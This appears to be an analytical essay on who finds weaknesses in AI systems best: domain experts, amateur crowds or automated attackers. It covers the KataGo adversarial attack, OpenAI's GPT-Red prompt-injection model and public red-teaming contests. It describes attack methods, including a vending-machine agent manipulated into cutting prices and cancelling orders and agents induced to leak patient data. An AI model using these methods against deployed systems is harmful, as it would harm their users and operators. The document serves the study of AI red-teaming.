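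Most of the wrong answers involved vision, and some of these failures were already surprising people years ago. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), people who had to guess an AI system's answers to questions about pictures expected it to count well, but systems of that time counted badly. The 2026 test still includes a category for counting objects.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed in ways that would shock people, so their results can't be used to estimate how often human expectations are wrong. The results do show that such failures still exist in the best models, and that members of the public noticed many of them. An expert panel might have rejected some of the questions, since reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of specialist knowledge, were told that a question isn't necessarily good just because it stumps models. But the study didn't compare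 the social media users who noticed failures with a panel of experts, and some of those users may have been experts themselves.

### When an expert's hunch deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. They set out to map their disagreements and found few. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise arises only under conditions like these.

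Nurses in intensive care for newborns meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, partly from signs opposite to those in adults. Experts who predict the long-term course of world politics do not meet these conditions, and they have done no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Experts can also be skilled at only some parts of their job. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be skilled with accounts receivable but much less so at spotting signs of fraud. They call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Professionals may not notice where their skill ends, because a faulty intuition feels the same as a sound one. A virologist's confidence that a model has no dangerous gaps could be such a faulty intuition, since the virologist has had years of feedback about viruses but perhaps only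 a week of it about the model.

How well an expert facing a new machine meets the two conditions depends on the machine. A game program that misjudges the same shape every time is regular enough. A language model that goes wrong in fewer than 1% of its replies to a question is much less regular, and its developer may replace it within months. Even in games, where results come quickly, feedback is limited because players learn only about the moves they try. A professional who never tries an odd-looking formation can lose a thousand games without learning how the program handles it.

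Feedback can even be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he made his own predictions come true. Professionals who use KataGo to check their moves have a milder form of this problem, because when it misjudges a position, they will learn its mistake as the correct answer.

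Gailly and Kramnik came much closer to meeting the conditions. Gailly played HandTalk repeatedly and saw what happened, and Kramnik practiced for months on a copy of Deep Fritz. Neither had to give up what he knew about the game. Kahneman and Klein also say that true experts can notice when something does not fit the usual pattern, which should help them here. A Go professional who watched KataGo overlook a threat to a large group would recognize the mistake at once, but the hard part is reaching such a position.

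### Worse than novices, or only no better?

Sheridan and Reingold gave 17 chess experts (rated 2223 on average) and 17 novices (club players without a rating) the same four positions. In one position, the familiar move was good but not best, and 8 players in each group chose it, so the experts were no better or worse at resisting it. Over all four positions, the experts chose clearly better moves than the novices.

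Bilalić and colleagues review some other experiments in which experts did worse. Waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles that suggested a misleading baseball answer. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, experts still beat novices, but deep changes gave the experts more trouble.

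Bilalić and colleagues don't think these results show that experts are inflexible, because each task lay outside the experts' expertise. Serving drinks differs from judging angles, and bridge with new rules is a new game. Their objection is fair for chess, but it may support the opposite conclusion for testing machines, because finding a program's faults is also related to, but different from, the task the expert trained for. Bridge with new rules resembles chess against a program that Levy could beat by doing nothing. Even so, the experts in the bridge experiment remained ahead.

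None of these experiments tested experts and novices on finding faults in a machine. They make it plausible that a specialist will sometimes do no better than a novice at this task, but the claim that a specialist will sometimes do worse is supported only by analogy.

KataGo's history is a problem for the stronger claim. It lost to the adversarial policy through a blunder that a beginner could avoid, the sort of mistake a professional would not think to look for. But amateurs, who had fewer professional habits to get in their way, had also played against KataGo for years, and as far as anyone knows they didn't find the flaw either.

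## Third view: people search too little, and machines search better

If amateurs and professionals both missed KataGo's flaw, the reason may have little to do with expertise. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, and someone who plays every day of their life sees almost none of them. Perhaps people find rare flaws only by luck, and a program that plays a million games will find them even if it is bad at Go. The KataGo attack is the best evidence for this view. But KataGo had played tens of millions of games without exposing the flaw, so the number of games can't be the whole explanation.

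### The rules of Go

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move. Neighboring stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes it off the board. A surrounded group is in danger unless it encloses two separate empty points, which the opponent can't fill at once.

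A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side scores a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point surrounded only by its own stones. When people play, they first agree on which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them. Wang and colleagues used computer Go rules that omit this step, so an uncaptured dead stone usually still counts.

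### How KataGo learned

KataGo learned by self-play, over about 57 million games. Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then looks ahead from the position, adding one future position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. At each of its own turns in the look-ahead, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

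$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average winning estimate over the positions already searched after $c$, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for $c$. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ count the positions searched so far from the current position $x$ and after the move $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have looked good so far, and the second favors moves that the network rates as likely but that have been searched little. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the moves the search favored and its estimates match the result, so the next search starts from a better network.

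This works extremely well on average. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with no search is as strong as a weak professional, and that with 512 visits per move it is more than 600 rating points above the best human player.

Self-play also protects KataGo against simple tricks, because a copy that stumbled on one would win with it, and training would then correct the mistake. But KataGo learns only from positions in games between two copies of itself. If a plan looks terrible to a strong player, neither copy will try it, so the network gets almost no practice in answering it.

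### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second, much smaller network to beat it, starting from random play. The second network learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

They also changed the search. When the adversary looked ahead, it used the rule above for its own turns, but drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network instead of assuming the best reply. Its look-ahead therefore included the mistakes KataGo was likely to make, which makes this an automated form of anti-computer play.

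A network that plays at random would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn very little. The team therefore trained the adversary first against an early, weak version of KataGo that did no search, and moved on to a stronger version whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games (later, more than three-quarters). The second of their two adversaries went through 28 of these stages, and in the last one KataGo used 131,072 visits per move.

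### Two flaws

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones over the rest of the board. KataGo's network estimated that KataGo was far ahead, so KataGo passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for most of its territory because of the scattered stones.

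Some people suspected that KataGo was following human custom, under which both players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that it lost under rules it was trained on. Both points are correct, but I doubt many Go players would have been impressed by such a win.

The team then stopped KataGo from passing while the game was still undecided. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the training against that version and got a second adversary, which used a completely different method. It also worked on KataGo without the patch:

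| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Second adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

Training the second adversary took 14% of KataGo's training compute, or about six years on a single graphics processor. The adversary played about a million games in training. KataGo had played over 50 times as many and still had the flaw. The adversary needed fewer because every game was practice at beating one opponent. It remained a beginner at Go, and the novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

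The search also had a weakness that resembles the Einstellung effect. Once the first adversary had a winning trick, more training only made it better at that trick. The second flaw appeared only after people had blocked the first.

### One game, move by move

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which the patched KataGo played Black, with 1,600 visits per move, against the second adversary. The adversary opened poorly. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90%, and a strong human player would also have had a large advantage in that position.

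On move 20, White began to build a small square group that was dead by normal standards. White's other moves were mostly near the edges, which left the center to Black. The team suspects this helped later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

On move 74, White started to use the "dead" stones. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones around the small group joined up into a ring, while White slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. The ring was running out of ways to escape, but KataGo did not defend it. Black could have saved it with a simple move at any time before move 189, and the team thinks someone who had played Go for a few months might have found that move. After White's move 189, Black had lost both the ring and the game, although play went on for another 109 moves.

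In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. David Wu, who created KataGo, thinks this happens because information about a group spreads through the network from stone to neighboring stone. In a ring, the information can go all the way around, and the network can't detect that it has returned to where it started. The network may then count the same liberties several times and judge the group to be very safe. In a test that fits this theory, the team changed the color of a single stone to break the ring. The position was still worth almost the same to a good player, but many versions of KataGo evaluated it very differently.

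More search helped KataGo, but not enough. The team took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each with a winning move still available, and gave it a billion visits to find one. It chose a losing move in all five. So a machine can search a huge number of positions and still miss a mistake that a beginner might notice, probably because the network's estimates contain the same error throughout the lines it searches.

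### Hard to find, easy to use

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, a version of KataGo that other people ran. Pelrine also beat this program each time after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost certainly beat any human or machine.

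In Pelrine's plan, the player first builds a small group that the program will surround, then surrounds the resulting ring and makes its capture certain before the program reacts. The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This takes some skill at Go, but much less than beating KataGo in the normal way.

Pelrine's version also worked on another program, Leela Zero. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, since it had trained on KataGo and its search still expected KataGo's replies. Other people have since beaten both of these programs, and two more, with the ring attack. So people were able to understand the idea behind the attack and adapt it to new opponents. (The KataGo team has since tried to train the flaw away, with partial success.)

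### Had anyone been looking?

Lack of access did not keep Go players from finding either flaw in the years before the attack. KataGo's code and network are public, so anyone could run a copy, play it as often as they liked and look inside it, which gave people better access than the adversary had.

Human players had much less practice at attacking KataGo. A person playing one-hour games for eight hours a day would need about 350 years to play a million games. All of KataGo's users together may have played that many, but they were mostly trying to play good Go, and nobody collected their failures and learned from them.

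People did find other faults in Go programs. Wang and colleagues list several, mostly from conversations with Wu. In a ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and programs often misjudged whether the group would escape. They also sometimes miscounted the liberties of very large groups, and went wrong in certain complicated openings. Wu had dealt with these problems in KataGo through special code or extra training examples. Michael Dennis, one of Wang's colleagues, built a position by hand that a person would find easy to win, but from which KataGo lost 40% of the time against a copy of itself. This position helped inspire the project, though it was quite unlike anything in a real game.

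Some programmers may have known that Go programs misjudge rings. The team learned of this only after training the adversary, and says it was not known that anyone could exploit the problem consistently. Players lacked a way to get from an empty board to a position with a doomed ring. The route is long, and a player following it seems to be losing badly for well over 100 moves. The adversary was already relying mainly on rings about halfway through its training, but until shortly before the end it struggled against versions of KataGo that used search. A person who tried the idea a few times would probably have lost every game and given up.

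This supports the third view, but only for weaknesses that take many steps to reach. As far as anyone knows, no group of professionals has spent a year looking for weaknesses in KataGo, so we also don't know what such a group would have found.

### GPT-Red

Language models allow a better comparison between people and machines, because many people do try to break them. Automated testers used to have a poor reputation. OpenAI once wrote that they tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that didn't work. Like the first KataGo adversary, they kept repeating what had already worked. By late 2025 the company was training automated attackers by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success) to test its web-browsing agent, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

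OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort, which used as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs. GPT-Red is a language model that attacks other language models, mainly by prompt injection. It sends an attack, reads the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it together with a varied group of defenders, in simulated situations where an attacker controls something like an email, a file or part of a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their user's task. The KataGo adversary practiced against fixed versions of its opponent, but GPT-Red's opponents improved during training, so it had to keep finding new attacks.

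OpenAI then had GPT-Red and human red teamers attack GPT-5.1 in the same set of scenarios, which were new to GPT-Red. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, and the human red teamers succeeded in 13%. In a second test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that was running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

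Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that GPT-Red also found a type of attack its makers say they had never seen before. An automated tester that finds an attack that is both new and effective has overcome the problem OpenAI once described.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself and uses it to train the models it sells. Early versions helped train each new model since GPT-5.3, and the finished version supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6. The new type of attack worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of the GPT-Red attacks that OpenAI calls direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. This last figure measures how well the model resists the attacker it trained against, and other attackers may do better. Still, people could not have replaced GPT-Red in this role, because training needs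 far more examples of successful attacks than a human team can write.

### Was the comparison fair?

A gap of 84% to 13% looks decisive, but OpenAI does not say how many attempts or how much time each side had. The number of attempts matters a great deal when one success is enough. Suppose people succeed in 13% of scenarios, and that a machine no better than they are tries 13 times as often. If each round of attempts has the same independent chance of success, the machine will succeed in

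$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{13} \approx 84\%$$

of the scenarios. In reality some scenarios are harder than others, so it would take more than 13 times as many attempts. But a program could easily make them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) says that GPT-Red runs far more attacks than any team could by hand.

GPT-Red also appears to be more skilled. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. GPT-5.5 had instructions to attack but no special training for it. Both attackers were programs, so neither had a human's limits on speed or patience. GPT-Red succeeded on more tasks and produced less text. Ten tasks is a small number, but the result suggests that training improved its individual attempts.

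We also don't know who OpenAI's human red teamers were, because it gives no details of their experience or pay. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the public contest with 464 participants that the scenarios came from, but OpenAI ran its test on an internal copy. The 13% result would be striking if the testers were among the best in the field, but we could learn little from it about what a skilled attacker could do if they were employees who spent only an afternoon on the test.

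Some comparisons define success differently for people and machines. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports on a contest in which people attacked AI agents for a top prize of $8,000. An attack counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and also completed its user's task. The automated attacks in the same study had to meet only the first condition.

### People with scripts and people without

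*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges over 400 days. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a free website where anyone can try to break language models in challenges such as getting a model to reveal a secret it is supposed to keep. When users automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they did everything by hand.

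This compares people who wrote scripts with people who didn't. Only about 5% of users automated anything, and they were presumably better programmers and more determined than the average visitor. Mulla and colleagues also counted users as automated if they mixed manual and automated methods on the same challenge. These mixed cases, just over half of the total, succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for pure automation.

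The way the sessions were sorted makes the gap harder to interpret. The researchers inferred from users' behavior, rather than by asking them, whether they were running a script. They first labeled any session with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and any session with 10 or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier on these and similar labels, and used two language models to judge the less obvious cases. The number of attempts was the classifier's most important input. Someone who tried three times and gave up would count as a manual failure, so the study partly compares persistent people with people who quit. Two-fifths of all users never solved a challenge.

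Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated average is hard to reconcile with their totals, since 868 sessions of that length would contain nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated average can be at most about 72. At 72, automated sessions would still involve nine times as many attempts as manual ones, for a success rate 22 percentage points higher.

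The advantage doesn't seem to come from people using scripts only on easy challenges. In the study, automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although only one or two people used it on some of them. Mulla and colleagues point out that users tend to write scripts for the hard challenges, because easy ones aren't worth the effort.

This also helps explain why people who succeeded by hand were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. Many of those quick successes must have been on challenges that nobody would bother to automate, but good guesses clearly helped too. One person built each attempt on the model's previous answers and solved a challenge on the 12th attempt by asking for the secret in an unexpected way. In another challenge, a script failed 613 times before it succeeded. Mulla and colleagues think a person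 would have dropped that approach after a few dozen failures. They recommend that people come up with the ideas and use programs to work through the variations.

Neither GPT-Red's test nor Crucible compared machines with domain experts as such. Getting a vending machine to lower its prices or a chatbot to reveal a password takes no knowledge of medicine or virology. A computer can also check whether these attempts succeeded, as it can check who won a game of Go, and automated search depends on such checks. GPT-Red could learn from a huge number of attempts because OpenAI had defined success in advance for every scenario. A program can also produce thousands of answers about a chemical process, but someone has to know enough chemistry to tell which of them would work and be dangerous.

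## Fourth view: outsiders find more because there are more of them

GPT-Red probably outperforms human red teamers partly because it can try more attacks. A large crowd has a similar advantage, even if nobody in it is especially skilled. According to the fourth view, this explains most of what looks like special talent in outsiders, and domain experts look worse mainly because there are so few of them. Anyone can open a chatbot and try to break it, many people enjoy trying, and a few of them will succeed.

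### How the weaker group can find more

Take an invented example in which 100 experts and 100,000 amateurs look for weaknesses in a new model. Each expert has a 2% chance of finding one, and each amateur has a 0.01% chance. The expected number of finds is the number of people times each person's chance:

$$\text{experts: } 100 \times 0.02 = 2 \qquad \text{amateurs: } 100{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 10$$

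Each expert is 200 times as likely to succeed as each amateur, but together the amateurs find five times as many weaknesses as the experts. If everyone starts at the same time and works at a steady pace, the chance that an amateur makes the first find is 10 in 12, or 83%. Journalists would then report that an amateur had beaten the experts, and would probably not mention the 99,990 or so amateurs who found nothing.

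If each group had 100 people, the amateurs would find 0.01 weaknesses on average and the experts would find two. A company with room for only 100 testers would therefore be wrong to hire amateurs just because a larger crowd of them found more.

The calculation includes only people who are looking for weaknesses, and most of KataGo's users were not. Curiosity, prizes and free access matter because they lead users to start looking.

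An average chance of 0.01% could also describe two very different crowds. In one, every amateur has the same 0.01% chance, and those who succeed are just lucky. In the other, 50 of the 100,000 amateurs have a 20% chance each and the rest have none. The expected number of finds is 10 in both, but in the second crowd they all come from those 50 people, who are each ten times as likely to succeed as an expert. We can tell the two crowds apart by looking for repeated success, because someone who has found one weakness has a 0.01% chance of finding another in the first crowd and a 20% chance in the second.

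### Who tries to break language models

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of about 900 chatbot users, roughly a quarter of whom said they had tried to jailbreak one. The share was about a third among men and a sixth among women. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits, and wanting information it had refused to give were about equally common motives. If the same share holds elsewhere, a chatbot with ten million users has 2.5 million who have tried to jailbreak one, far more people than any company could hire.

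The group that publishes its results is much smaller. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of its members in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They started with the people most active in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a professional computer security tester, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Half had a graduate degree, including eight with doctorates. Two had finished only high school, and one had dropped out of community college.

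These people were outsiders to chemistry or medicine, but many had backgrounds in computing. "Amateur" describes their motives better than their backgrounds. Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some worried about what would happen if nobody showed the public how easily the models' safeguards failed. A few wanted a job in the field, and many mentioned the recognition they got online when a post did well.

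They worked largely by trial and error. Several compared the work to magic or alchemy, and one described it as "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks". Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. Few kept organized records, though many thought they should. A member of a professional red team said the team had begun with an academic framework, but when it moved on to systems that produce text, it started over and did what people on Twitter were doing.

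Sharing made the group more productive than the same number of people working alone. Members posted their results on Twitter, Reddit and chat servers, and others adopted and modified whatever worked. Fortune (2023) reported that in early 2023 someone named Albert set up a website where visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. A beginner who visited such a site could start from the best attack posted there. The invented example leaves out this effect because it treats each person's chance as independent of everyone else's.

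One of the 28 estimated that "maybe at most like a dozen" people were really active. This is one person's guess about one website, but it is a problem for the fourth view. If a dozen people produced most of the well-known early jailbreaks, they didn't outnumber the experts at the companies that made the models. The dozen may have come from the millions who had tried ChatGPT by then, but in that case the size of the crowd mattered mainly because it made the crowd more likely to include them.

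More recent interviews show that red teaming has become a profession, and suggest that domain experts are rare in it. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Most were engineers, researchers, product managers or full-time red teamers, and only one was a domain expert, in risk and crisis management. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse collections of test prompts, and recommended using domain expertise when defining harm for such collections. The 17 people in China are not a representative sample, since researchers found many of them through one another. But if domain experts are nearly this scarce among testers, they would account for few of the weaknesses found, even if they were very good at finding them.

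### Two large contests

Public contests give better numbers because the organizers record every attempt. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the largest on its Arena website. In the spring of 2025 it held a month-long challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the design. Participants attacked AI agents (models that can use tools such as a shop's ordering system) in 44 simulated jobs. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's data. The organizers hid the models' names and released new scenarios each week. An automated judge quickly ruled on each claimed success, and experts at the institute decided appeals.

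*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a later contest that was limited to prompt injection. This contest was also harder, because in 32 of the 41 scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave its user an answer that showed no sign of it.

| | 2025 agent challenge | Later prompt injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
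| Length | a month | three weeks |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per participant | about 900 | 585 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |

In both contests, participants beat every model at least once. More attempts clearly helped. In the later contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, succeeded, but 12,000 attempts still produced dozens of successes.

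The prize money also helped, and it bought a lot of work at about 10 cents per attempt in 2025. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people, so more than nine in ten participants got nothing (Gray Swan, 2025). To encourage newcomers, the rules offered $100 to each of the first 50 new users to beat a model, according to Gray Swan. The top ten could also get fast-tracked job interviews with the company and the institute.

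*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the participants expert red-teamers. For people who had never beaten a model before, that is generous.

### Luck, persistence or skill?

If everyone in the 2025 challenge had made the same number of attempts with the same chance of success, each person would have had about 31 successes. Through luck alone, the best of 2,000 people might have reached about 50. The top ten actually had between 835 and 924 each. They were half a percent of the participants, but they had about 14% of all successes and won 31% of the prize money.

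The five leaders tied at 924 unique successes, and Gray Swan separated them by speed. Since 924 is 44 scenarios times 21 models, these five people had probably beaten 21 of the 22 models in every scenario. One model joined the contest very late and may not have counted. If it didn't, 924 was the highest possible score, and the ranking doesn't show how much better the five were than the rest.

Luck can't explain these results. Persistence might, but it is more likely that the leaders succeeded much more often than average. At the average success rate, a person would need about 27,000 attempts to get 924 successes. Over 30 days, that is 900 attempts a day, or one every 40 seconds for ten hours a day. Someone with a script might manage that many, but the leaders would also have had to beat the hardest models as often as the easiest.

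Persistence played a bigger role in the later contest. The 50 most active people, 11% of the total, accounted for about 88% of the successes, and the paper takes such figures as a sign that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. But the top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the attempts. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with about 80 attempts and 2.5 successes for everyone else. If the same people were at the top of both lists, they succeeded about once in 31 attempts, the same rate as the others, and had more successes because they made about 60 times as many attempts.

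Equal success rates probably understate the skill of people who stay in a contest for weeks, because they use up the easy targets and move on to harder ones, and some of their failures will have been deliberate experiments. Persistence is also useful in a tester, whatever its cause. Still, the equal rates are a good reason not to assume that whoever tops a leaderboard is unusually talented.

Attacks that could be reused across scenarios are better evidence of skill. Among the successful attacks, the organizers found five groups of nearly identical ones that had worked in at least three scenarios. Four people out of 464 each wrote one of the four largest groups alone, and nine people wrote the fifth. The largest group contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

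These groups also show why a count of successes can mislead. The 63 successful attacks in the largest group were small variations on one idea, so they may represent only one discovery. The person behind them may have been very skilled, or may have had one lucky idea and reused it. A better test of skill would be whether the same people also did well in the next contest. Gray Swan seems to expect that they will. Croft writes in *Agent Red-Teaming* that the company has hired or contracted more than fourteen Arena winners to attack models and design new scenarios.

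Successes also differ in quality. The organizers tried a sample of successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A crowd could therefore collect thousands of successes against weak models without learning how to beat a strong one.

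How much a tester's skill matters depends on the difficulty of the task. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 11 challenges in September 2025. About 98% of active participants solved the first challenge, and about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defense. Almost any single tester would find a weakness like the first one, so adding more testers hardly helps. A crowd is most useful for weaknesses that few people can find, when nobody knows in advance who those people are.

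### What the winners did for a living

Little is known about the winners' jobs, since most competed under nicknames. Croft reports that one of the five joint leaders of the 2025 challenge worked in a neighboring field, application security, at the video game company Blizzard, and then also took a job attacking models for Gray Swan. But the best performer on the original Arena, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

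Nobody choosing testers by credentials would have picked a lawyer, but entry was open, so the lawyer could take part and show how good they were. In this respect the crowd resembles the second crowd in the invented example, where most people contribute little and a few are better than the experts.

People also move between the two groups. In *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, Croft describes competing in the September 2024 contest from Puerto Rico during power cuts. Croft later co-wrote the paper on the 2025 challenge. Anyone who counted Croft as an outsider in 2024 would have had to count Croft as an insider a year later.

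A winner of a 2024 exercise at DEF CON, the hacker conference, has also explained why they won. Participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model came with a document listing its abilities and limits, with figures such as the share of toxic questions the model would refuse. To win, participants had to show that the model misbehaved more often than the document claimed, or in a way the document didn't cover. A single bad answer was not enough. A panel of judges assessed their reports.

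The winner of the prize for best single submission worked at CSET and published an account there. The winner first tried an ordinary jailbreak, which earned a small reward. On the second day, the organizers added a harder level that required hundreds of samples, and the winner asked an organizer what kind of flaw they wanted. The winning report showed that the model would give legal advice, which was often false, and invent legal documents. The judges sent back an early version because it had only eight of the 20 test questions it needed. The model's developers then added a warning to the document that the model might give professional advice and could not replace a qualified person.

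The winner attributes this success to understanding what counted as a flaw, knowing in general what language models do badly, and having a sense of which failures would hurt people. None of these involves making more attempts than anyone else. The winner mentions no legal training, but argues that a developer would need a panel of lawyers to test a model properly on legal advice.

Winners' explanations deserve some suspicion, because someone had to win and the people who lost may have understood the task just as well. We would need the losers' accounts too before crediting the result to these three things.

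### When the crowd gets smaller

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest yet, offering $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection. Kahn's report on the relaunch suggests that the advantage of numbers is shrinking. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, says that clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models of 2024 within about a day. Models have since become much harder to break, and the targets are now agents with tools. Setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

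The Arena's chat server grew to about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson says the number would have fallen if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. Membership is a poor measure of how many people compete. Participation fell from almost 2,000 people in the 2025 challenge to 464 in the later contest, which would fit Fredrikson's account, although the later contest was shorter and offered less than a quarter of the money.

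In the invented example, harder targets reduce both the number of amateurs and each one's chance of success. If only 10,000 of the 100,000 amateurs stayed, with the same 0.01% chance, they would find one weakness on average, while the 100 experts would find two. Gray Swan is trying to slow this decline with exercises for beginners and training certificates. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become fairly competent without years of experience, though he has a business interest in attracting newcomers.

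### The attempts nobody reports

We mostly don't know the real numbers for the invented example. To estimate an expert's chance of success, we would need to know how many experts tried and failed. But a virologist who spends an afternoon on a chatbot and finds nothing has no reason to publish that, and neither does a Go professional who looks for a flaw in KataGo and gives up. The problem is at least as bad for amateurs. Inie and colleagues sought out the most active people, so we can't use their interviews to estimate how many others tried a few times and stopped.

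Contests record failures better than any other source, but they also lose participants. Of the 504 people who registered for the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, 287 never took an active part. Neither Gray Swan paper breaks down results by profession, so we can't tell whether any doctors or chemists who took part did better or worse than the rest.

The public record also omits some successes. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and the vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. If domain experts do much of their testing under such agreements, the public record will understate their success. Criminals who find a weakness also keep quiet about it, and nobody knows how many there are.

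The record also depends on what testers think to look for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that institutions in richer countries make most collections of test prompts, and that most of the prompts are in English. A model might fail badly when a migrant asks about residence rules in their own language, and a crowd of thousands could miss the failure if none of them spoke that language. Adding more testers who don't speak it would increase the number of attempts, but each attempt would still have almost no chance of finding the failure.

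## Fifth view: domain experts find the failures that matter

According to the fifth view, domain experts look weak as testers mainly because people count failures without weighing how much each one matters. Suppose someone with no training in chemistry gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. This would count as one success in a contest whether the instructions were wrong, available in any library, or correct and hard to find elsewhere, though a chemist could often tell the difference.

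### Getting an answer and judging its harm

For a jailbreak to hurt anyone, several things have to go right for the attacker. As a rough formula,

$$\text{expected harm} = p_{\text{answer}} \times p_{\text{correct}} \times p_{\text{carried out}} \times \text{damage}$$

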